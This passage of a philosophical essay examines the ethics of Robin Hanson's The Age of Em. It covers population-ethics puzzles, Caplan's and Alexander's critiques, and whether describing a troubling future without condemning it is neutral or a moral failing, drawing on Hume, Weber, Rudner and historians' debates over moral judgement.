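which is still more than the humans' 640 billion. The total view prefers a world with three billion tortured slaves to one in which 8 billion people flourish. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* discusses the general version, the Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which enough lives that are barely worth living can make up for any number of hellish ones.

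Rejecting the conclusion also causes problems. The average view implies that it is wrong to have a very happy child if everyone else is even happier. It also implies that adding people in agony can make things better. If ten people have a welfare of −100 and we add ten more at −90, the average rises to −95.

Critical-level views imply what the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius called the sadistic conclusion. With a critical level of 2, adding our trillion mildly happy ems scores −1 trillion, while adding a billion people in misery, at −50 each, scores only −52 billion. If we had to add one group or the other, adding the miserable people would be better on this view.

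Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology or for Public Policy?*, report formal proofs that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion without giving up some other principle. *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, describes ways to avoid it. For example, extra happy people might count for less and less as their number grows, or some excellent lives might be worth more than any number of mediocre ones. One can even deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C. All of these have counterintuitive results of their own. Arrhenius and Andersson (2022), in *The Repugnant Conclusion*, point out that the problem affects not only utilitarianism but every theory on which welfare matters at least when other things are equal.

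Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö argues that it isn't repugnant, because most people's lives are already not far above the level where life stops being worth living. If he is right, life in the em world would not be much worse than most people's lives are now.

People who aren't convinced should probably put little weight on any of these rankings when deciding whether to make ems. All of the theories give badly wrong answers in some cases, and these tend to involve huge numbers of people whose lives are only slightly good, which is what the em world might be. The rankings also compare populations with other things equal, which they wouldn't be if making the trillion ems meant that the 8 billion humans lost control of the world.

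### Scores out of ten

Caplan tried to find out what Hanson himself thought. At Econlib (2016), he asked Hanson to rate three things from 0 for hell to 10 for paradise: the Earth as it is, the em era as the book describes it, and an em era that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson protested that his values had no bearing on the book, and then answered:

| Future | Hanson's score |
|---|---|
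| Humans continue without any AI until they die out naturally | 2 |
| Humans reach the em era | 5 |
| Humans reach the em era, and biological humans die out a year later | 4.9 |

Caplan's first question was about the Earth today, but Hanson gave his 2 to a whole future in which no form of AI ever appears, which is hardly possible now that AI exists. He took Caplan to be asking about the value of everything that will ever happen, and gave the em era a 5 because it offers a decent chance of continuing further. So we can infer very little from the 5 about whether it's good to be an em. Someone could think em life fairly miserable and still give that score if they thought ems would lead to something splendid.

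Caplan was appalled by Hanson's score of 4.9. In a reply at Econlib, he wrote that human extinction would be "the worst thing that ever happened", and that even an infinite number of ems wouldn't make it less bad. He was sure that Hanson would be horrified to watch robots kill everyone he knew, and couldn't understand why Hanson felt no need to reconcile this with his scores. Hanson answered in the comments that a fall from 5.0 to 4.9 is a "HUGE harm" if the future as a whole is hugely valuable. He added that Caplan's horror made sense only to people who think nothing matters unless it is made of the right atoms.

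Hanson is right that a tenth of a point is 1% of the distance between the worst possible future and the best, which could be a great deal. But his scores imply that he would choose ems and human extinction over humans without AI by a wide margin.

He is less convincing about the atoms. Caplan thinks ems would feel nothing, but someone who believes they are fully conscious can still share much of his horror. Suppose 8 billion people die violently, and each loses half of a life worth 80. The total loss is 320 billion. If there are a trillion ems with a welfare of 1 each, and their number doubles every month, then on the total view new ems make up the loss in about twelve days. But this does nothing for the people who died. People have a claim not to be killed, and creating someone else doesn't satisfy it.

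Caplan's question left open how the humans die out, which matters a lot. If they gradually stop having children, or all upload because they want to, nobody has killed anyone, and 4.9 is a less shocking number. Peter Gerdes, one of Caplan's readers, doubted that extinction would even be permanent, since ems could presumably build human embryos from stored genetic data.

Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who writes Slate Star Codex, objected on different grounds. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson reports with some surprise that Alexander gives the em world a low moral value even though he sees it as full of happy, complex creatures. In his review, Alexander concedes that a world of people who are really happy working eighteen hours a day is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. But he points out that *Brave New World* also has plenty of food, little crime and full employment, and he is willing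 to defend his own values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary".

Hanson asked readers to look at the em world from its residents' point of view before rejecting it, as they might hope their own ancestors would look at ours. Alexander answers that approving of whatever our descendants value would commit us to approving of anything. This seems right, but it doesn't tell us which values to keep. Someone in 1800 could have used the same argument to defend serfdom. Alexander needs a reason to think that leisure, family and idle curiosity are worth more than a taste for serfdom. There are plenty of such reasons, but an em might also recognise them.

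Alexander's low opinion is partly about what could come next. He worries that firms would tweak ems until the ems could think only about the task in front of them, and that this would be a step towards an economy of machines trading with each other for no one's benefit. Hanson replied that the book cites research on how many breaks and holidays make workers most productive. That is some reason to expect ems to get time off, but only as long as nobody finds a tweak that makes it unnecessary.

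Ozymandias, who writes the blog Thing of Things, thought the em world generally sounded like a very nice place and hoped to have descendants who would live there.

Ordinary people might judge by another standard. In *Choices*, the book's chapter on how to evaluate the em era, Hanson describes a study by Bain and colleagues in which people considered possible societies in 2050. They cared mostly about how warm, honest and friendly the people in them would be, and very little about population, pleasure, poverty or freedom. Hanson suspects this is partly a way of showing respect for social norms. If people do judge futures like this, they might rate a trillion friendly ems living at subsistence fairly highly, which is a reason to be wary of the standard.

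In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, Hanson tells readers who study the details and still want to disown their descendants, "I cannot confidently say you are wrong."

### Farmers, foragers and the people alive today

Hanson compares humans on the margins of the em economy to the foragers and subsistence farmers on the margins of ours, though he expects most humans to be comfortably retired. A farmer in 1700 would have disliked much about modern life, but few of us think that was a good reason to prevent it.

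The comparison has some weak points. Industry took generations to replace farming, so farmers could usually keep farming until they died, and their grandchildren could move to the city instead. The em era begins and ends within a year or two, after people have already planned their lives. Farmers could also join the new economy by taking a factory job, while a human can join the em economy only through a scan that may kill them. The foragers' example isn't very reassuring, because settlers took most of their land and killed many of them.

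If returns kept pace with an economy that doubles every month, someone who invested $1,000 would have about $4 million after a year. Someone with no savings would still have nothing, and could no longer earn a wage. A government could therefore prevent a lot of destitution cheaply by giving everyone a small stake before the first ems arrive.

That works only if ems respect what humans own. Hanson thinks they might, because the institutions that the strong use to keep peace among themselves can also protect the weak. This argument has some merit, but colonists often scrupulously respected each other's land titles while ignoring those of the people who already lived there.

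Shulman and Bostrom raise a problem that would remain even if the ems were perfectly honest. Suppose the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of digital life in total. If each month of human life has a welfare of 80 and each month of em life has a welfare of 1, the energy produces 80 units in the human and 120 in the ems. On the total view, it should go to the ems. And because the ems could spend any spare income on making more copies, there could always be more ems with claims to resources. Shulman and Bostrom warn that failing to respect the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, while respecting them naively "could be disastrous for humanity".

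The argument that happy lives justify creating ems also favours existing ems over the humans who made them. Humans can defend their own interests much more easily before they create ems, because refusing to create them leaves nobody with a complaint, at least if Narveson is right that there is no duty to make happy people. Once the ems exist, turning them off to save energy would be killing them.

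### Baum's case for waiting

Hanson prefers the em era largely because he hopes our descendants will last longer if they reach it. Baum, writing for Scientific American, isn't sure they will, and calls the balance of risks "murky". Fast, clever uploads might deal with global warming and nuclear weapons better than we have, but if they all live in a few giant cities, a few big bombs could kill everyone.

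Baum thinks there is a case for holding off on the neuroscience and imaging research that would make uploading possible until people better understand whether they want it. But the same research helps doctors, and imaging technology helps people find landmines. Baum concludes that the near-term benefits probably outweigh the risks, though some lines of work may eventually need limits. Baum also argues that people should start thinking about this now, because it could be too late once the technology exists.

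Someone with Hanson's values has good reason to agree about waiting, because if the long future is worth as much as he thinks, thirty years is a tiny part of it. By his own scores, a delay that improved the em era's prospects from 5 to 5.1 would do as much good as preventing human extinction a year into that era. Some people who would have liked to upload would die during the delay, and their loss deserves some weight. The more serious problem is that a delay helps only if everyone who could make ems observes it, and Hanson's forecast assumes light regulation.

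## Describing a future without endorsing it

Hanson gave Caplan his scores out of ten under protest. In the same exchange at Econlib, he insisted that he appears in the book "as an expert on facts, not on values". He told Fitch that he tries to be "positive and not normative", meaning that he wants to say what is likely to happen, not whether it would be good. He added that he isn't recommending the em world and that it isn't his job to make readers like or dislike it.

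Several critics read approval into the book anyway. Steven Poole called the em world a "hellish cyberworld" and the book's tone "strikingly misanthropic", and wondered why Hanson had arranged to be frozen at death if this was the future he might wake up in. Introducing an October 2016 interview with Hanson, Nikola Danaylov called the book an "efficiency utopia", in which votes are for sale and leisure is taxed. He complained that technology and economics are only a "how", and that Hanson had forgotten to ask what people want and why. Andrew Hickey called the book "one of the most inadvertently horrifying works ever created", partly for what it suggested about its author's psyche. Hanson reprinted that line on the book's website, Age of Em, among dozens of mostly admiring comments.

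Hanson answered Poole that describing a world somebody dislikes doesn't make him a hater of people. He added, "For the record, I don't now see the em world as appalling", and said he would be disappointed if seeing it up close changed his mind. So he has an opinion about the em world, and claims only that the book doesn't depend on it.

In a reply to Hanson, Caplan accused him of a "motte-and-bailey", which means making a bold claim, retreating to a modest one when attacked, and later returning to the bold one. According to Caplan, Hanson regularly presents the em era favourably, responds to people who find his arguments unconvincing by saying he is only describing it, and is advocating it again within days.

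Hanson's interview with Fitch gives Caplan some support. In it, Hanson compares himself to a traveller back from a foreign land, whose neighbours will doubt his loyalty if he seems too fond of the foreigners. He doesn't expect to make readers love the em world, but he hopes they will think "it's not as bad as you thought maybe". That hope concerns readers' values as well as their beliefs. But a traveller can also improve the foreigners' reputation just by correcting a false belief about them.

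### From "is" to "ought"

Hanson's defence relies on a point that David Hume made in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that moral writers would describe how things are for a while, then suddenly start saying how things ought to be, without explaining how they got from one to the other. For the em world, the missing step might look like this:

1. Most ems will earn barely enough to keep running.
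2. It is bad for people to have to live like that.
3. So the em world will be bad in at least one way.

The conclusion needs the second premise, which no forecast of wages can supply. It's also a mistake to infer that a future won't happen because it would be terrible. Hanson suspected Poole of this mistake, and complained that disliking the em world "seems to translate into disliking my analysis". The complaint was only partly fair, since Poole also questioned the forecast itself and its sources. Hanson pointed out that the references take up 31 pages.

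The sociologist Max Weber turned Hume's point into a rule for scholars, usually called value freedom. He thought a scholar could work out what a policy would lead to and what would be lost by adopting it, but couldn't show scientifically that anyone ought to adopt it. He therefore wanted scholars to make clear to their audience, and to themselves, where the facts stop and the evaluation starts. He still expected scholars' values to determine what they studied, and he denied that objectivity had anything to do with moral indifference.

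Economists make the same distinction between "positive" and "normative" claims. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that people who disagree about economic policy mostly disagree about its effects, so better positive economics would settle many of their disputes. That may be true of minimum wages, but it seems much less true of ems. Even if Caplan and Hanson agreed on every wage and working hour, they would still judge a future with ems very differently, because they disagree about whether ems matter.

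Some people go further and conclude that value judgements are merely subjective. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, complains that many people have come to accept this philosophical claim as common sense. Hanson doesn't need the claim, because he can say that his evidence about wages doesn't show whether the em world is good and still allow that someone else could show this.

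### Choosing among true statements

A writer who avoids saying what ought to happen must still decide which facts to include. Sen (1980), in *Description as Choice*, argues that describing something means choosing, from all the true things one could say about it, the ones that are relevant for some purpose. Two honest people with different purposes can therefore describe the same thing very differently.

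Sen's own writing on India is an example of selective description. Gasper (2023) explains in *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* that Sen deliberately emphasises the role of public argument in Indian history, partly because others have neglected it and partly because it supports democracy and secularism today. Sen doesn't present this as the only relevant picture, but Gasper thinks he sometimes goes too far, writing as if the tolerant emperors Ashoka and Akbar were typical rulers. It is legitimate to choose what to emphasise, as long as the description doesn't imply that it is more common than it is.

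When Caplan objected to Hanson's remark that almost all humans once lived on near-subsistence wages, Hanson replied at Overcoming Bias that calling something "worth remembering" isn't the same as saying "don't worry". He's right that the remark is true and relevant. But it's equally true and relevant that most people who lived on those wages would have taken more if they could, and that their descendants have shown little wish to go back. A writer who mentions only the first fact hasn't lied or said that low wages are good, but has made them look better than they would with the other facts included.

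### The subject and its boundaries

A common reply is that values may guide the choice of subject, as long as they don't influence the answer. For example, a tumour will respond to a drug in the same way whether the doctor studies cancer out of pity or for money. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, describes how philosophers separated the "context of discovery" from the "context of justification" so that they could keep values out of justification.

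Hanson clearly had values of this kind. In a profile by Wescott, he argues that academics have neglected a duty to society by ignoring more speculative work, and that studying the past now brings diminishing returns compared with studying the future. Someone can agree with both claims and still hate the em world, so Hanson's holding them isn't evidence that he endorses it.

Hanson told Fitch that he concentrates on the settled em era because it should be easier to understand than the transition. He compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, and says theorists usually work this way. But the transition contains many of the things people would most want to condemn, such as the destructive scans, the botched early emulations, and the sudden loss of everyone's wages. Hanson's reason for spending little time on them is respectable, but a reader who judged the whole future by the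 settled era would judge it too kindly.

### Descendants, slaves and shareholders

When a firm ends a spur, a writer could describe this as retiring a worker, deleting a file or killing a person. All three phrases can refer to the same event, but each suggests a different moral judgment of it.

Hanson defended the word "people" as a matter of readability, but that defense works less well for "descendants". According to Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Hanson tells readers early on to stop if they can't see the point of "envisioning the lives of your descendants". Caplan objects that almost everyone thinks of their descendants as biological humans. Hanson had a neutral and much shorter alternative in "em", and he could apply economics to ems without treating them as anybody's family. "Descendants" mainly encourages readers to care about ems as they would care about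 their grandchildren, so it seems to be the clearest case of the book's vocabulary introducing a value.

Elsewhere, Hanson's vocabulary makes the future sound worse. He writes that robots will be "dominating the world" and "sidelining ordinary humans". In an assessment at Bet On It, Caplan calls this language "lurid" and asks how Hanson expects readers to react to it. On Hanson's own account, the humans are rich and own much of the economy, and nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars themselves. Hanson replied that he had used worried audiences' own words to acknowledge their concerns, which would be an odd choice if he were trying to promote the em world.

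A blander word doesn't always solve the problem. Putnam's best-known example is "cruel", which both describes and criticises. A historian who writes that a king's cruelty provoked a rebellion would explain the rebellion less well by calling the king "strict". "Slave" is similar. If the law lets an owner keep an em from quitting and punish it for trying, "worker" leaves out the most important fact about its job. "Slave" would be false, though, for an em that is merely poor and can leave. A writer who avoids the accurate word because it carries a moral charge is no more neutral and tells the reader less.

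### Two per cent of the book

Caplan objects to the book's emphasis. He writes that if Hanson were really agnostic about whether ems are as human as we are, about half the book would be about biological humans during the em era, but the actual share is "more like 2%".

It's not obvious that half is the neutral share. Suppose an author allots space according to how many beings are likely to matter, in a world of 8 billion humans and a trillion ems. If the author thinks there is a 39% chance that ems matter, humans get

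8 billion ÷ (8 billion + 0.39 × 1,000 billion) = 2%

of the pages. To give humans half, the author would have to put the chance at about 0.8%. So someone with serious doubts about ems could still write a book with Hanson's proportions, and the 2% doesn't show that he secretly took their humanity for granted.

Nobody really allots pages this way, and there are other sensible methods. An author could give most space to what will happen to biological humans, since all the readers are biological humans, or to whatever is hardest to imagine, which is roughly what Hanson did. He replied to Caplan that his goal was to show how much he could say about the scenario, and that "very little happens to biological humans" during it.

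Caplan called this last claim bizarre, and he seems right. By Hanson's account, humans become extremely rich people of leisure almost overnight. Caplan wanted to know how happy they would be, how many children they would have, and what would happen to their politics and religion. These are ordinary questions for a social scientist, and Hanson answers similar ones at length about ems but not about humans. The omission makes the book much less useful for judging the em era by its effects on humans, though it doesn't prove Caplan's suspicion that Hanson thinks humans are unworthy of attention.

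### The professorial monotone

Scott Alexander wrote at Slate Star Codex that Hanson keeps up "a sort of professorial monotone", whether he is describing the pipes that cool future buildings or the love lives of the people inside. Hanson spends two pages on the swear words ems might use, and Alexander began to wonder whether Hanson was joking.

Hanson chose this manner on purpose. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he hopes to sound more like a history text or a business casebook than a comic book. He explained to Fitch that people tend to think wishfully and apply simple moral principles with few exceptions when a subject is distant and abstract, but pay more attention to what is practical and true when they think about concrete details. Reading a chapter on plumbing may therefore put people in a better frame of mind for forecasting than reading one on human destiny.

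That seems a good reason for the detail, but the book's model, the business casebook, is usually read by people learning to be managers and tends to present problems as a manager would see them. On the first of five pages that Caplan picked at random to discuss, quoted in Bet On It's *Hanson's Predictions*, Hanson explains that the em economy is more competitive in the sense of "more easily replacing low-efficiency items and arrangements". To a manager, replacing something inefficient is plainly an improvement, but an em about to be replaced might describe it differently and just as accurately.

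Whether a flat tone sounds like approval depends on what readers expect. A coroner can describe a murder without expressing horror, and readers don't take this as approval because they know what a coroner's report is for. A friend who described the same murder in the same tone over dinner would seem callous. Hanson meant his book to be read as neutral description, as a coroner's report is, but there were few earlier books like it to lead readers to expect that.

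### How sure to be before saying so

Values also affect how much evidence a writer needs before making a claim. The classic argument comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, and goes roughly like this:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. So the scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough.
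4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to make a mistake.
5. So scientists have to make value judgements as part of their job.

Rudner compares a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be defective. We demand much more certainty before declaring the drug safe than before declaring the buckles sound, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

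Suppose the evidence gives an 80% chance that most ems would be free, and an author has to write either that they would be free or that they would be slaves. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, the author should write that they would be free. But if false reassurance is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the same evidence gives reassurance an expected harm of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for the alarm. The author should then write that ems would be free only if the chance is above 90%.

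A scientist could try to avoid this problem by writing "80%" and leaving the rest to the reader. Rudner replies that the scientist would then be accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 80%, which raises the same problem again. Many philosophers find this reply weak, because someone can be 80% confident of rain without accepting a theory about their own confidence. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, denies that Rudner's paper establishes its conclusion. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics have found faults in the argument, but defends the conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. These scientists have to report what they know in a form that others can use, and converting messy evidence into "likely" or "at least 30%" involves deciding which errors to risk.

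Hanson partly avoids this problem by estimating how often the forecast as a whole will be useful, but even this depends on what counts as useful. He says the engineer John Watkins did a good job in 1900 of predicting life a century later. Alexander judged the same predictions by a different standard and found only eight of the 28, or 29%, even somewhat correct.

Hanson does not estimate how likely ems are to be enslaved. He wrote at Overcoming Bias that he had been "careful not to claim that ems would not be slaves", and had only suggested that there was no good reason to expect most of them to be. This puts the burden of proof on those who expect mass slavery. Someone who thought it worse to wrongly dismiss mass slavery than to wrongly predict it would ask for good reasons to expect most ems to be free.

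The same problem arises over whether ems would take everything humans own. Hanson calls it "a reasonable hope" that humans will live as the retirees of the em world. Caplan supposes that each generation of ems has a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity. If about a hundred generations of ems pass in one human year, humans have roughly a 40% chance of losing everything that year (1 − 0.995^100). Hanson answered that he had expressed a hope without guaranteeing it.

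Caplan's 0.5% is made up, and his calculation works only if the risk in each generation is independent of the others. If the uncertainty is instead about whether the laws protecting human property are durable at all, surviving ten generations would be good evidence of surviving the next ninety. Even so, Hanson's answer is unsatisfying because "a reasonable hope" could mean a 90% chance or a 30% chance, and anyone deciding whether to let the em era begin would need to know which.

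Forecasts that match what their author wants deserve extra suspicion. Alexander calls the book partly a "manifesto" because Hanson assumes that competition will push ems towards the best institutions, and he counts among these prediction markets, a kind of betting market he invented and has promoted for decades. Watkins used similar reasoning when he expected English to drop the letters C, X and Q. In Hanson's defence, someone who thinks an institution works well has a reason both to promote it and to expect others to adopt it. He also predicts things that few people would wish for, including less creativity and more conformity. But the argument that ems will adopt whatever is efficient needs independent support wherever it leads to something Hanson already wanted.

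Caplan thinks Hanson's book gets the facts badly wrong. At Econlib (2016), he estimated that at least 90% of its details are wrong if people copy the most robot-like workers and treat them as slaves. If he is right, the book fails as a forecast, however neutral it is.

### Whose values should judge the em world

Hanson thinks ems would have different values from ours. In his view, growing wealth has made people more liberal over the last few centuries. He expects near-subsistence wages to bring back some attitudes of poor farmers, with more religion and more pressure to conform. If ems approve of things we condemn, it isn't obvious whose standards should apply.

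The philosopher John Danaher has proposed a field of study for questions like this, which he defines in *Axiological Futurism* as a systematic inquiry into how human values could change. The inquiry can be descriptive, about how values are likely to change, or normative, about how they should. A society might change its list of what is good and bad, which beings it thinks matter, or how it ranks them. Ems would have made the first kind of change if they saw nothing bad in a one-hour life, and the second if they stopped caring about slow retirees.

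Danaher compares describing future values to tourism. A historian can work out what it was like to believe that the sun goes round the earth without believing it, and a futurist can explore unfamiliar values without adopting them. This closely resembles Hanson's traveller, and it's a good answer to anyone who thinks that describing em values sympathetically means sharing them.

But we can describe the em world as a tourist would and still not know whether to judge it by em values. Danaher summarises the historian Ian Morris's theory that societies tend to adopt values that suit how they get their energy. Farming societies depended on heavy manual labour, often by slaves, and came to regard great inequality as right. A slave-owning society could therefore be judged acceptable by its own dominant values. If the em economy shapes values in the same way, most ems' approval of their world will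 partly reflect what their employers need.

The same theory also casts doubt on our own values, since it explains our dislike of inequality by our use of fossil fuels. Danaher says there is no guarantee that our present values are correct. So each side needs to give reasons for its values.

*Two notes on Axiological Futurism* (Lundgren 2023) suggests that the field should concentrate on disagreements and on comparing sets of values. This seems especially useful for ems, because a society seldom has only one view of itself. Slaves in farming societies presumably didn't all share their owners' view of slavery. If a spur asks to go on living, its complaint comes from inside the em world, so nobody can dismiss it as the prejudice of people from another age. But if no em objects to having a body two millimetres high, outsiders who are repelled by the idea probably just aren't used to it.

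A futurist's emphasis should depend on the purpose of the work. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, notes that axiological futurism can be a value-neutral tool, but that people often use it to help make decisions. When they do, they should look for possibilities that are both realistic and especially harmful, even if their exact likelihood is unknown. A realistic possibility needs some positive support, such as a known mechanism or a historical precedent. A return to slavery among ems has both, since cheap copying would make slaves easy to produce and many past societies accepted slavery.

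Hanson offers his book as a baseline for people deciding whether to intervene. By Hopster's standard, he should therefore discuss em slavery at length, even if he is right that most ems would be free.

### The neutrality a writer can achieve

No description can be free of values, because somebody has to choose the subject, the words and how much evidence is enough. Rudner suggested that objectivity requires being precise about which value judgements one has made. Hanson could have told readers in a sentence or two that he regards ems as people, finds their world fairly attractive, and gives humans little space because he finds ems more interesting, so that readers could correct for these judgements.

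A more demanding test is whether readers with opposed values can all find the facts they need to reach their own verdicts. Hanson gives readers who care about total happiness much of what they need, including roughly how many ems there would be, how hard they would work and what their leisure would be like. Readers who care about rights learn less, because they need to know how many ems couldn't quit. Those who care most about biological humans get only about 2% of the book. These gaps are a better reason to criticize the book than its calm tone, and Hanson could have filled them without condemning anything.

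It also helps to have more than one author. Danaher cites *The Age of Em* as a vivid and effective work by a single author, but warns that such work is often narrow and biased, and recommends that people from several disciplines work together. After the book was published, Caplan provided some of the missing perspective by asking the questions about humans that Hanson had left out.

Poole and Hickey were horrified by what Hanson himself described. If he had been trying to make the em world look good, he would presumably have left out the subsistence wages and the copies that last an hour. So the charge that he disguised advocacy as description looks mostly wrong, though calling ems "descendants" and giving a reassuring history of low wages are fair examples of disguised advocacy.

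## Whether leaving out disapproval is a moral failing

A writer who isn't secretly promoting a terrible future could still do wrong by failing to object to it. One reader who replied to Caplan at Econlib was surprised that people talk about the future only in terms of "what will happen" and not "what should happen". Applied to *The Age of Em*, the complaint goes roughly like this:

1. Some of what the book describes would be seriously wrong.
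2. Its author knows this, or should know it.
3. Anyone who describes something they know, or should know, to be seriously wrong ought to say that it is.
4. Hanson hardly ever does.
5. So Hanson has failed to do something he ought to have done.

The first premise is easiest to support when it's about particular practices. People can reasonably disagree about whether the em world would be good overall, but hardly anyone who thinks ems can suffer would defend torturing them to make them work faster, or erasing a spur that is asking to live.

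The second premise is harder to apply to Hanson, because he doesn't find the em world appalling and so, for most of it, had no disapproval to leave out. A critic can say that he ought to disapprove, but that is a complaint about his values, and adding insincere regret to each chapter wouldn't answer it. Caplan goes much further than silence when he calls mass em slavery a great outcome. If ems do feel, he has praised an atrocity, but how much we should blame him depends on whether he had good reason to think they feel nothing.

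The complaint is strongest where Hanson does disapprove. He objects morally to slavery enforced with pain, and he said so on his blog after the book came out. Did he owe readers of the book that statement too?

### What people may infer from silence

Suppose a manager says over dinner that it's fine to erase a copy that asks to go on living, and a guest who disagrees says nothing. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks the manager is entitled to assume that the guest hasn't rejected the claim. As Klieber (2024) explains in *Conversational silence, reconsidered*, Goldberg reasons that people in a conversation normally cooperate, and that a listener who hides a disagreement leaves the speaker with a false impression. Goldberg also lists ten languages with a proverb saying that silence means acceptance.

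This is only a default, and it doesn't hold if the guest is afraid of the manager, if objecting would be improper, or if the subject is too trivial. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, thinks the default is too idealised because it ignores how conversations go for people whom others systematically push aside. Goldberg's chapter *Silence Misinterpreted* replies that the default helps to explain what is so bad about silencing people. If nobody took silence for acceptance, a frightened person's silence would mislead fewer people.

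Klieber objects that silence can express dissent even when none of Goldberg's exceptions applies. An example from the philosopher Paul Grice seems to fit. A guest at a genteel tea party calls Mrs X an old bag, and an appalled silence follows, which nobody present would take for agreement.

These arguments are hard to apply to a book. No em manager is making claims to Hanson that he could reject. Hanson writes hundreds of pages but leaves out disapproval, and Klieber treats omitting something as a different kind of silence from saying nothing.

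Swanson (2016) argues in *Omissive Implicature* that when someone doesn't object although people expected them to, this suggests that they lacked sufficient reason to object, all things considered, but doesn't show why. When a man on a crowded subway car shouts abuse at an Arab woman and nobody intervenes, the other passengers may agree with him or be afraid of him. Swanson thinks the same can apply to a whole body of work, where readers expect an objection somewhere but not at any particular point.

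A reader who expected Hanson to condemn em slavery can fairly infer that he saw too little reason to do so in the book, and he did, because he thought it wasn't his job. Approval of slavery is only one of several possible explanations for the omission, and Hanson does not approve of it.

Swanson also describes how silence can lead to more silence. Everyone at a restaurant table might want hot sauce but not want to send the waiter on a special trip. The longer nobody speaks, the more it seems that nobody wants any. If ten futurists all dislike the idea of erasing unwilling copies, but each leaves it to somebody else to say so, a newcomer may conclude that the experts see no problem. This is a better reason to worry about missing disapproval than anything a reader could infer from one book.

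### The duty to object

We might have a duty to object even if nobody would misread our silence. In *The Duty to Object*, Lackey (2018) gives the example of someone at a departmental gathering who says that a colleague plagiarised part of a book. If you know that this is only a rumour, you ought to say so, whether or not you expect to convince anyone. But nobody could object to every false or harmful thing they hear, so Lackey compares this duty to the duty of charity, which requires us to give something but lets us decide when and to whom.

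How much the duty requires depends partly on whether others have already spoken up. If three guests have corrected the rumour, a fourth can stay quiet. It also depends on status, because people listen more to those with expertise or power, who usually risk less by speaking. In an emergency, people no longer have a choice. If a cancer researcher hears a colleague recommend a treatment that she has found over three years of research to be useless and often harmful, she has to object immediately.

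Lackey argues only for a duty to object to what people assert, and Hanson mostly reports what people would do. But much of that duty's force comes from a more general duty to prevent harm when we can do so with little sacrifice, so it seems reasonable to extend it to practices. Before *The Age of Em* came out, Hanson was one of very few people who had thought about such a world in detail, and as a professor he was someone others might listen to. On Lackey's account, that made his duty fairly strong. It became weaker once Poole, Caplan and Alexander had all objected in public.

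Hanson could choose where to meet a duty like this, such as in a lecture or a blog post, so leaving the objection out of the book wasn't necessarily a breach. He would have much less freedom if a healthy reader wrote to say that the book had persuaded her to have her brain destructively scanned next week. It would be monstrous to reply that he was an expert on facts and not on values.

A direct question also makes silence harder to defend. *A Duty Not to Remain Silent* argues that refusing to blame can be as hypocritical as blaming, and that some people have a duty to blame if asked. Hanson does fairly well by this standard. He gave Caplan his scores, though under protest, and told Poole plainly what he thought of the em world.

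*Silence as complicity and action as silence* (Donohue, 2024) describes another way silence could be wrong. On the usual accounts, people are complicit in a wrong if they help cause it or intentionally take part. Donohue thinks they can also be complicit by failing in their duties towards other people's moral thinking. For example, someone who knows that a colleague is sexually harassing his students and doesn't report it is complicit, even if the silence didn't cause the harassment.

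The harassment case doesn't count against Hanson, because the silent colleague's failing was to withhold information. The university already knows that harassment is wrong, but it needs to find out that harassment is happening. By the same reasoning, a forecaster's first duty to people deciding whether to allow ems is to tell them how many might be slaves. If they know that and still need to be told that slavery is bad, a sentence of disapproval probably won't help much.

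### The historians' quarrel

Historians have argued for well over a century about whether to condemn what they describe. That debate is a close precedent, since Hanson described his way of studying the future to Fitch as "pretty much the same thing" as how historians fill in gaps in the past.

In 1887 the Catholic historian Lord Acton criticised Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, for being far too gentle with popes who persecuted heretics in his history of the papacy. Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt comes from a letter to Creighton. He wanted historians to judge everybody by one moral code and, if they presumed anything about the powerful, to presume the worst. Creighton answered that people who sincerely thought heresy was a crime had perhaps made an intellectual mistake but weren't necessarily wicked, and that history written in Acton's way would be a dreary record of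 wickedness.

Acton and Creighton were partly answering different questions. *Excuse and justification* (Pleasants, 2021) distinguishes justifying an act, which means showing that it wasn't wrong, from excusing a person, which means accepting that the act was wrong but blaming them less for it, perhaps because they could hardly have known better. Creighton's point about sincere belief might excuse the popes, but it doesn't justify burning heretics. He could have called the burnings wrong and still been gentle with the people who ordered them. A writer could likewise condemn the erasure of unwilling spurs without despising an em who grew up thinking of it as forgetting a party.

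Herbert Butterfield, a Cambridge historian, took Creighton's side in the 1930s and after the Second World War. He argued that historians can't know enough about anyone's mind to judge how much blame they deserve, and that a historian who has called someone wicked tends to stop asking why they acted as they did. He also thought readers of a full account of a massacre don't need the historian to tell them it was terrible.

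Isaiah Berlin replied in his 1953 lecture *Historical Inevitability* that if we think of people in the past as having made choices, we can't help thinking that some of those choices were bad. A historian who tries to remove every trace of this judgment, he argued, ends up describing people as if they were weather. Berlin later explained that he was only denying that historians should try to purge ordinary language of praise and blame, not asking them to preach.

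E. H. Carr took a middle position in *What Is History?* in 1961. He thought historians should not judge individuals but could judge institutions, so they could condemn a slave-owning society without condemning each slave owner. He suspected that condemning individuals often served to excuse everyone else. He thought many Germans after the war were happy to hear about Hitler's personal wickedness because it spared them a judgement on the society that had produced him.

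The most thorough recent defence of judging the past is Donald Bloxham's *History and Morality* (2020). Bloxham, a historian of genocide, argues that such evaluation is legitimate and often important for historians, and that most of them do it constantly without admitting it. Histories with every tacit judgement removed would look very strange.

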